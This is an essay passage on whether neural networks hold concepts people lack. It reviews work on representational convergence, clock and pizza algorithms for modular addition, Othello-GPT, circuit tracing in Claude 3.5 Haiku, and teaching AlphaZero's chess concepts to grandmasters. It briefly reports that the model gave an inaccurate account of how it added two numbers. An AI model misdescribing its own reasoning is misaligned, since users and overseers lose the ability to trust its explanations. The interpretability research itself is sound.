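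The surviving agreement may be rather coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued that in a set of only 1,024 pictures, two networks may have the same nearest neighbour for a picture because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision network might match a car with another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model might match its caption with a description of the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the two kinds of network had in common fell from 13.5 to 0.8 percent, which is still far above chance. Agreement between two vision networks, or between two language models, held up as the set grew. So did agreement between a vision network and a language model when the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbours.

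The evidence against wider convergence is also in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself make the CKA trend disappear. This calibration changed the correlation between model size and score from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each network, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of four families. But LLaMA-1 had only three model sizes in this test, and in a third family a different way of scaling the activations was enough to reverse the trend for the middle layers. Whether models converge in overall geometry therefore remains an open question, though both sides accept that image and text models share some coarse structure.

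The difference between coarse and fine agreement matters more to the question about concepts than which measure is best. Koepke and colleagues find that image and text models represent similar broad categories of things in the world, which people also have. The models organise the details within a category differently from each other, so those details are a better place to look for unfamiliar concepts.

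Agreement between networks also doesn't show that their shared structure reflects reality, which is the more ambitious part of the Platonic hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) treats this claim about reality separately from alignment and finds it unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions rules out chance agreement, but not a quirk that pictures and captions share. If photographers usually take pictures of cows in meadows and writers usually mention the meadow, both kinds of network may represent cows as close to grass.

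### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Even perfect convergence among networks wouldn't show that people share their concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two independently trained models could converge on a distinction that people can't adequately describe. For example, two networks might sort a hundred mushrooms by the same pattern in ultraviolet light. The networks could match exactly on which mushrooms are most similar, while people, who can't see the pattern, sorted them by colour. The adversarial patterns that fool several image classifiers but that people don't notice may be a real example of such a distinction.

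Agreement among networks is evidence about people only if people are converging on the same representations, and some research suggests they may be. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks represented things in ways similar to biological brains, and others in which networks judged visual similarity much as people do without being trained to imitate them. They suggest that this is because brains and networks both have to extract structure from images, text and sounds. Pierucci and colleagues mention the more specific hypothesis that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses, while features found in only one network may not. If this hypothesis is right, the mushroom networks would be an exception.

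Other explanations for the resemblance have less to do with the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and that they choose designs that suit the available hardware. Networks built by people with the same aims and chips could converge even if very different kinds of intelligence were possible. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports signs of convergence among networks that learn to predict how a visual scene will change, but finds limits that depend on a network's design.

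The argument for convergence also applies only to systems that do many different tasks. Huh and colleagues note that a single-purpose system may find shortcuts that are useless for other tasks. Their hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to AlphaGo, which only had to play Go.

### Learning from human text

Language models have a more direct connection with human concepts. People choose words according to distinctions they care about, so a system that predicts those words well will benefit from tracking the same distinctions. For instance, distinguishing jealousy from ordinary anger helps a model predict how a story about a jealous husband continues.

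Abdou and others (2021), as reported by Huh and colleagues, found that language models trained only on text place colours at distances that closely mirror how different the colours look to people. Huh and colleagues repeated the comparison and added an arrangement calculated from how often colours appear together in photographs. The arrangements from language models and photographs all had roughly the same layout as CIELAB, a standard map of colours based on human perception. A model can therefore learn something about how colours look from text alone.

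But a shared layout doesn't determine which concepts a system has. Russian and English speakers could arrange every shade of blue in the same order and still divide the shades in different places. Colour is also an easy case, because three dimensions can represent it well and people often write about it. The same result for "fairness" or "recession" would be more impressive, but there is no standard map of how people perceive those.

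Researchers can also look for the categories a model uses without specifying them in advance. *Asking without Telling* (2020) did this with BERT and ELMo, two early language models. The researchers trained a probe to answer a yes-or-no question by first assigning each case to one of several unlabelled groups. Some groups matched existing categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others, such as large and small numbers, were distinctions missing from the linguists' labels. These are familiar concepts too, though researchers using this method are more likely to report groups they recognise. More recently, Zhao and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, recovered hierarchies of emotions from language models' predictions, with more complex hierarchies in larger models.

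An AI system's use of human words is weaker evidence that it shares human concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, illustrate this with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist learning an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a part still attached to a rabbit, or one moment in a rabbit's existence. Whenever the speaker points at one of these, he also points at the others, so more pointing won't show which one the word means.

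Minsky could reply that the simplest meaning is almost certainly the right one, but some misunderstandings don't involve odd or complicated meanings. Rane and colleagues describe young children who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and then say that the tall glass contains more. The children use the word "more" fluently but don't yet have the adult concept of volume. Similarly, Aristotelian and Newtonian physicists both talked about "motion", but the Aristotelians also meant changes of quality, while the Newtonians were concerned with the mechanics of moving bodies.

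Adults can find out what a child means by asking more questions, and the child can learn by pouring the liquid back. Rane and colleagues argue that to align their concepts, people rely on this kind of interaction and on shared experience of the things their words refer to. A model trained only on text has had neither the interaction nor the experience. They also warn that a model may relate "man" to "king" in the same way as "woman" to "queen" without using those concepts as people do.

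Text also contains regularities that its writers never intended. A model might learn that certain habits of punctuation are typical of legal contracts, and use them to predict the next word. An editor could describe that pattern if someone pointed it out, but other patterns might be as hard to describe as the joint relation between clause depth, punctuation and text length that Pierucci and colleagues imagine. Training rewards the use of any regularity that improves prediction, so training on human text encourages a model to learn human concepts but does not limit it to them. The argument from human text also does not apply to systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples.

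### Good outputs from disordered internals

A model can even behave as if it had a familiar concept when nothing inside it corresponds to that concept. Koepke and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues (2025) as showing that systems can behave the same way although their internal representations don't match. Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly representations "fractured", meaning that the network handles a single regularity in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled", meaning that it mixes up regularities that ought to be separate.

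Two networks could draw the same symmetrical face in different ways. The first has one feature for the width of both eyes. The second draws each eye with a different set of units, and the units for the left eye also affect the mouth. Nobody could tell the networks apart from their drawings. But if researchers intervened to make the eyes wider, the first network would draw a symmetrical face with wider eyes, while the second might widen only the left eye and move the mouth.

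The first network has something like the concept of eye width, because it uses the same distinction for both eyes. The second draws the face correctly without that concept, so it shares fewer concepts with us, but it doesn't necessarily have an unfamiliar one instead. Its separate pieces may work only for this face, in which case they don't form a concept. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the network reuses any of the pieces when it draws a different face.

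## Unfamiliar procedures built from known mathematics

Researchers have worked out how the internal parts of a few networks fit together and tested their explanations by intervening on those parts. Some of these networks do arithmetic or follow a board game in ways that looked strange at first, but researchers were eventually able to describe each method in familiar terms.

### Adding by turning numbers into angles

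Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero on reaching a fixed number. Clocks do this with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add the numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. Their main network was a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, with only one layer. Its training data contained the answers for 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the other pairs right too, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

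A student would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network doesn't need a separate subtraction step, because angles a full turn apart, such as 420 and 60 degrees, point in the same direction.

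The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It can combine the coordinates of two angles *x* and *y* with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* × cos *y* − sin *x* × sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* × cos *y* + cos *x* × sin *y*

For 9 + 5, the cosine and sine of 270 degrees are 0 and −1, and those of 150 degrees are about −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

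The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 numbers on one circle, an answer that was one too high would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers. On one circle, for example, each number is 14/113 of a turn further round than the one before. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, while an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

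Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights and activations. Of the 512 units in its main processing step, 433 closely followed waves of a single frequency. A formula using only the five circles accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the scores of all possible answers. Interventions provided stronger evidence. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing everything else from its scores cut its average error by 70 percent. These results would be hard to explain if researchers had merely read the circles into the network.

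### The pizza procedure

Other networks solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which controls how much each part of a transformer's input influences the others. In another, the researchers fixed the attention so that it never varied with the input. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles as the clock procedure does.

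On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, as does the midpoint of 8 and 6. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies on the opposite side, in the direction of 1 o'clock. All these pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and their midpoints are all on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible sum has its own line, and the points closer to that line than to any other form two opposite slices of the circle, like pizza slices. The network finds the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint.

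The pizza procedure has difficulty with numbers that are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, which is on every line. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, yet 10 + 4 makes 2 and 1 + 7 makes 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. It got 32.8 percent of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4 percent with three.

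The same weakness shows which procedure a network uses. In the pizza procedure, the score of the right answer falls as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, while in the clock procedure the distance between them doesn't affect the score. When the researchers isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. The network with ordinary attention behaved as the clock formula predicts.

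Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each design can easily compute. The clock procedure multiplies coordinates, which attention can do. The pizza procedure needs only absolute values, meaning numbers without their signs, and units that turn negative sums into zero can compute these. As they gradually strengthened the attention, the networks switched rather sharply from pizza to clock.

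So even a simple problem and a fixed set of examples don't determine the procedure. This is a problem for extending Minsky's sparseness argument from ideas to methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the various solutions share one abstract algorithm. That is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' finding, since the clock and the pizza start from the same circles and differ in the next step. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the identities in a very different kind of system, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

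Nobody would teach a child to add this way, but a person could carry out the clock procedure on paper with a protractor, and the pizza procedure with only a ruler. Both use concepts that people already have, such as angle and midpoint.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. Its only task was to continue a list with a legal move, without being given the rules or shown a board. The move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time.

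Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up activations with different weights, were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than the 27 percent for the best linear probe on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer can combine activations in more complicated ways, and the best of these was wrong about only 1.7 percent. The network evidently had information about the board, but seemingly in a form too complicated for linear probes to read accurately.

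Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. They asked linear probes whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were right about up to 99.6 percent of squares, compared with about 75 percent for linear probes that looked for black and white. Black and "mine" coincide only when black is about to move:

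| Disc | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | yours |
| White | yours | mine |

A short calculation shows why a linear probe can't get from one description to the other. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If the activations contain only these two numbers, a linear probe has to work with a sum of the form

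*w*₁*m* + *w*₂*t* + *c*,

which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A black disc has either *m* = *t* = 1 or *m* = *t* = −1. The sums for these two cases add up to 2*c*, so *c* would have to be positive. A white disc has *m* = 1 and *t* = −1, or the reverse. Those two sums also add up to 2*c*, so *c* would have to be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A probe with an extra layer can succeed because it can, in effect, multiply *m* by *t*.

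The score of 75 percent fits this explanation. About 53 percent of squares are empty in the average position, and a linear probe can learn which ones. If it then guessed the colour of every disc, it would get roughly 76 percent of all squares right.

Interventions confirmed that the network uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of one disc by adding a direction to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

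The early failure was therefore a mismatch between two familiar descriptions, colour and ownership. The rules for legal moves are the same for both colours, so the network needs to track who owns each piece, as human players also do. Nanda and colleagues describe the mistake as "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a model that calculates gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this an indirect representation of distance, or a direct representation of the quantity in Newton's law.

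Their account doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the thirtieth move, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it represents the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues speculate that it may use a shortcut for crowded boards, such as checking whether a square is empty and whether the player's own discs surround it.

Researchers seem to have made a similar mistake about modular multiplication. Networks that had learned to multiply appeared to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they appeared this way because the method of analysis was suited to addition. For multiplication modulo 7, for instance, the natural order of the numbers is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, which are the remainders when 7 divides the powers of 3, starting with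 3⁰. To multiply 2 (from 3²) by 6 (from 3³), one adds the exponents to get 5, and 3⁵ leaves the remainder 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. Analysing the network by exponent left only a few frequencies and showed that its procedure was addition on a circle.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Networks that learn a single task may be easier to analyze than commercial language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces part of the model with about 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They traced how these features influenced one another and tested the resulting hypotheses by intervening on the original model.

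When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 and then for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In this simplified picture, the estimate can be off by up to 4 without changing the answer, so neither path has to do the whole sum.

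The researchers then asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught at school, but tracing showed the same features at work as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process. Its mistaken account affects how far users can trust a model's explanations, and shows that asking a model is a poor way to find out whether its procedures are like ours.

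The last-digit feature also meets the requirement that a concept be reused. In a table of astronomical measurements, it responds where an observation starts at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, ending at minute 45. It also helps to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995, or 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The concept is a familiar one, because anyone who knows the addition table knows that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5.

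Researchers still disagree about how other language models do arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models, including GPT-J, an older open model, represent each number as a point on a helix and use a version of the clock procedure to combine these points. A helix is shaped like a spiral staircase, so each point has both a height and a position around the circle. *All for One* (2025) recounts earlier evidence that models instead rely on many rules of thumb, each of which works for a limited range of sums.

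Researchers also disagree about how language models carry. In school arithmetic, a carry is a whole number, but *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that language models track a continuous quantity and round it, somewhat unreliably, to get a digit. On this view, mistakes would tend to happen when the quantity is near the boundary between two digits. By contrast, *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit representation of the carry in a small model trained to multiply, when a space before each digit of the answer gave the model somewhere to compute it. The paper suggests that large models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required one. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that how such models do arithmetic "remains open". These accounts all use familiar terms, but until researchers know which is right for a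 given model, they can't be sure the accounts leave nothing out.

### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to plan the rhyme in a couplet before it writes the second line. Language models produce text one piece at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues expected this one to improvise until it needed a rhyme. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted features for a chosen last word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

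They found such features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may have written the rest without planning the rhyme, or the tool may have missed the plan. Human poets also choose a rhyme first and write towards it, so the procedure is familiar to people, though it was surprising in a machine trained to predict the next word.

Later studies distinguish forward planning, which is representing the rhyme in advance, from backward planning, which is choosing words that lead to that rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of both in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only forward planning in the Qwen-3 family. In the family's larger models, altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme.

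To test for backward planning, the researchers kept the words that the altered model had written before the rhyme and had the unaltered model finish the line. If those words had been leading to the new rhyme, the unaltered model should have used it, but it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and found signs of a planned rhyme at the line break, which were stronger in larger models. Within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model showed a clear effect. If the models use what these probes detected, some procedures appear only in larger models, which have more parts for researchers to analyze.

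### Choosing cases that can be solved

Lindsey and colleagues end by describing AI as similar to our own intelligence in some ways but "entirely alien" in others. Their results on addition support this description if "alien" refers to procedures. Neither their study nor the work on clocks and Othello found a concept that people lacked. Together, these cases show that people can understand a procedure even if no person would use it or the first attempt to describe it failed.

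They give much less evidence about how often such attempts will succeed. Modular addition is an unusually favourable case, because researchers knew the right answer for every possible input and already understood the mathematics of waves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes that mathematics as "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a small network. For a task such as judging whether a joke is funny, researchers would have no answer key or formula to start from.

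The clock and the pizza are known to explain only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues successfully trained on modular addition, even though the task is simple. Only 34.31 percent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the detailed analysis of these for later. Their cut-off for counting an arrangement as circular was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have been nearly circular.

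The selection is stronger in studies of language models. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples "a biased sample" and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If they had tried 100 prompts and explained 25, all in familiar terms, the model could still be using unfamiliar concepts in any number of the other 75, from none to all, and even in the parts of the 25 that the explanations left out.

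The failures aren't evidence of unfamiliar concepts either. The method doesn't explain how the model directs its attention, and its substitute features reproduce the original activations imperfectly, so it can fail even when the model uses only familiar concepts. In a fairer test, researchers would choose a set of behaviours before knowing which they could explain, and report every failure. They could then return to the failures with better tools. If most of them, like modular multiplication, became simple once someone found the right description, that would be better evidence that language models use familiar concepts than hand-picked successes are.

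## Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

If better tools revealed a concept that people lack, researchers would have to decide what to do with it. Cappelen and Dever describe two options. People can build a bridge to the concept by finding one of their own that serves roughly the same purpose, or they can integrate it by acquiring it and using it themselves.

### Bridging

People can sometimes understand a machine's concept through a similar one of their own. Two people who use the same name seldom think of its bearer in exactly the same way, but they understand each other because their ideas are close. Likewise, a doctor could treat a network's category as "roughly pneumonia" if it covered nearly the same patients. People might also grasp part of a machine's richer concept, much as a description of a painting conveys some of what the painting shows.

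A bridge between contents that differ in kind is harder to find. In Cappelen and Dever's example, someone who hears "ouch" as the report "I am in pain" gets the meaning slightly wrong but still knows when to fetch a bandage, because the two expressions play similar roles. To bridge to an AI system's content, researchers would look for a human concept with a similar role. But our ideas about what content is for come from human life, where we use it to explain what people do, judge whether they are rational and change their minds. Cappelen and Dever think we would first need a less human-centred account of what content is for.

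Bridging also has a built-in limit, because it lets people work with a machine but can't teach them what the machine's concept adds to their own. Suppose the doctor uses "pneumonia" as a stand-in for the network's category, and the two agree on 98 of 100 patients. She will be wrong about the network's category on the other two, and those are the patients from whom she could have learned how it differs from pneumonia.

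### Integration and deference

To integrate a concept, people might start with a word for it and let the machine settle what the word means. Cappelen and Dever's invented word "gloobish", which the red light on an AI system governs, can work in either of two ways:

- With semantic deference, the machine is part of the meaning. "Gloobish" means having whatever feature the red light signals.
- With metasemantic deference, the machine only determines which property the word stands for. If the light flashes for property P, "gloobish" simply means P.

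Suppose the light flashes for a certain kind of crack in steel beams, and an engineer then rewires it to flash for rust. Under semantic deference, rusty beams are now gloobish, but under metasemantic deference "gloobish" still means having that kind of crack, so the light now misclassifies some beams.

Anyone can set up semantic deference by announcing a definition, but this gives only indirect access to the concept, since the speaker learns only which machine to consult. Metasemantic deference would make the machine's content part of our language, but Cappelen and Dever doubt that this is easy to achieve. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them and believing that they know more, and an AI system may not have knowledge in that sense. Deference might also determine what words mean only among people, not between people and machines. People might acquire a machine's contents by interacting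 with it for a while if those contents depend on causal contact with other users. But if the contents depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness, people may never acquire them, because the machine may be unable to take part in such conventions.

People may not understand a machine's concept even if metasemantic deference lets them refer to it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm" because other speakers could tell the difference. In the same way, people could have a word for a machine's concept and be unable to tell which things it applies to.

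People who study a machine could come away with a label, a skill or a concept. A label lets them refer to whatever the machine picks out. A skill also lets them classify new cases correctly when these resemble the ones they practised on. To have the concept, they must be able to reuse the machine's distinction in other situations and say what change to a case would put it on the other side.

### Extracting concepts from a chess program

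The most direct attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only from games against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players don't have.

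AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that when the search prefers one line of play to another, the reason is often a concept, and that the network represents this concept as a direction in its activations. To find the direction, they compared the activations along the preferred line, *z*⁺, with those along a rejected line, *z*⁻. They looked for a list of numbers *v*, with as few entries other than zero as possible, such that

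*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A list containing only zeros has to be ruled out, since it would satisfy every such inequality.

Suppose a network had only three activations, with these values:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) |
| After two moves | (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.5) |

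The direction (1, 0, 0) works because the first activation is higher on the preferred line after both moves. The direction (0, 1, 0) fails after one move, and (0, 0, 1) fails after two. In practice, Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points, which leaves fewer directions that fit by chance. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

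The researchers took positions from games in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This choice favoured concepts that the program learned late. The search still produced many directions that were useless, familiar or relevant to only one position, so candidates had to pass two filters.

Schut and colleagues first filtered the candidates by whether they could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each candidate, they collected positions that exemplified it and looked for a student, an earlier version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. These students improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Brief training on one concept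 could bring a student to a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training to reach. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In the layer they used most, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. They kept a candidate only if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the same number of human ones. For example, if positions from human games varied only in the first two of three activations, while AlphaZero's varied in all three, the candidate (0, 0, 1) would pass and (1, 1, 0) would not. The filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every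 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

This tests what happens in human games rather than what human players know. A grandmaster might have a concept that rarely appears in her games because her opponents avoid the positions where it matters. The rarity of AlphaGo's Move 37 is weak evidence for the same reason. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since any complex chess idea will resemble some known ones.

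### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each player received puzzles for a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were called or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

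| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent). Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small. If eight scores rose, two fell and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the gains must have varied enough to make the standard error at least 0.3. The average would then be less than three times its standard error, rather than about seven times. That is still some evidence of improvement, but Schut and colleagues are right to call the study a proof of concept.

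It is harder to know why the players improved because the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, had no comparison group that trained on random positions. A player who has just studied a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might do better on the next dozen by looking for the sort of move a computer would play. Schut and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gain, though they argue that players at this level always look for moves that aren't obvious. Researchers could check by teaching a player one concept and testing her on puzzles for another. If she improved as much on those puzzles as on puzzles for the concept she had studied, she would have learned something about AlphaZero's style in general.

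The scoring may also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players in the final stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. They had noticed the idea but didn't trust it enough to play it.

### What the grandmasters gained

On one of the concepts, a grandmaster's score rose from none of four to two of four. In his first practice puzzle, he put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke one of Black's pawns into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king less secure, so a few moves later White can give up the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn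 hasn't moved. In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster called that plan "not natural".

Each part of these plans is familiar to any strong player. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero combines the parts in a new way, but they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. So they measured how the concept's direction relates to the directions for concepts that people have named. The strongest links were with space, meaning control of more of the board, and with recapturing pieces. This is bridging in Cappelen and Dever's sense, since it places the concept near human ones without defining it.

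Players did not always learn the concept they were taught. One grandmaster had a lesson on another concept, which involved playing for space instead of winning back lost material. He found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but in a puzzle afterwards he rejected the correct pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move. AlphaZero's analysis shows that the rook is misplaced. The 2023 version suggests that people weigh such considerations differently from AlphaZero, for instance by giving king safety more priority.

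The players who improved seem to have gained a skill. They found better moves in positions they hadn't seen, which knowing a label alone wouldn't let them do. It is less certain that they gained the concepts, because the test measured only their moves. A better test would have the players sort a mixed set of positions by concept, then alter a position so that AlphaZero's plan no longer worked. A player who could do both would have the concept even if he couldn't put it into words.

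The study also can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because the teachability filter removed most candidates before any person saw them. Many were probably noise or applied to only one position. But the filter would also have removed any concept that one network can't easily teach another, and one might expect concepts that people can't learn to be among these. Schut and colleagues searched only for concepts represented by a single direction with few nonzero entries. Their results therefore give little support to the general claim that people can understand whatever matters in a machine's behaviour, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism.

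### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

The grandmasters learned from examples that nobody could fully describe, but researchers studying the eye looked for a description first and then taught it. They started from a 2018 study by Poplin and colleagues, in which a network predicted a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists had no known way to tell a patient's sex from these photographs.

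Later networks did less well. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained one on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health database, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives its accuracy as 86.5 percent, falling to 78.6 percent on photographs from elsewhere. The network therefore probably relied partly on features specific to the UK Biobank photographs, but it kept most of its advantage over guessing.

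Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to turn such a network's ability into something doctors could see. They worked in four phases:

1. They trained a network to tell the sexes apart.
2. They looked at images that highlight what influenced the network, and used them to write down 14 hypotheses about visible differences between male and female eyes.
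3. They tested all 14 on a separate set of photographs, and nine held up.
4. They tested those nine on another new set, and five held up again.

The last phase matters because a few differences will appear by chance if researchers test enough of them. If each test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, 14 independent tests will produce at least one false alarm about half the time. Five differences survived. Male eyes had longer blood vessels, with more branches and more branching points. The vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

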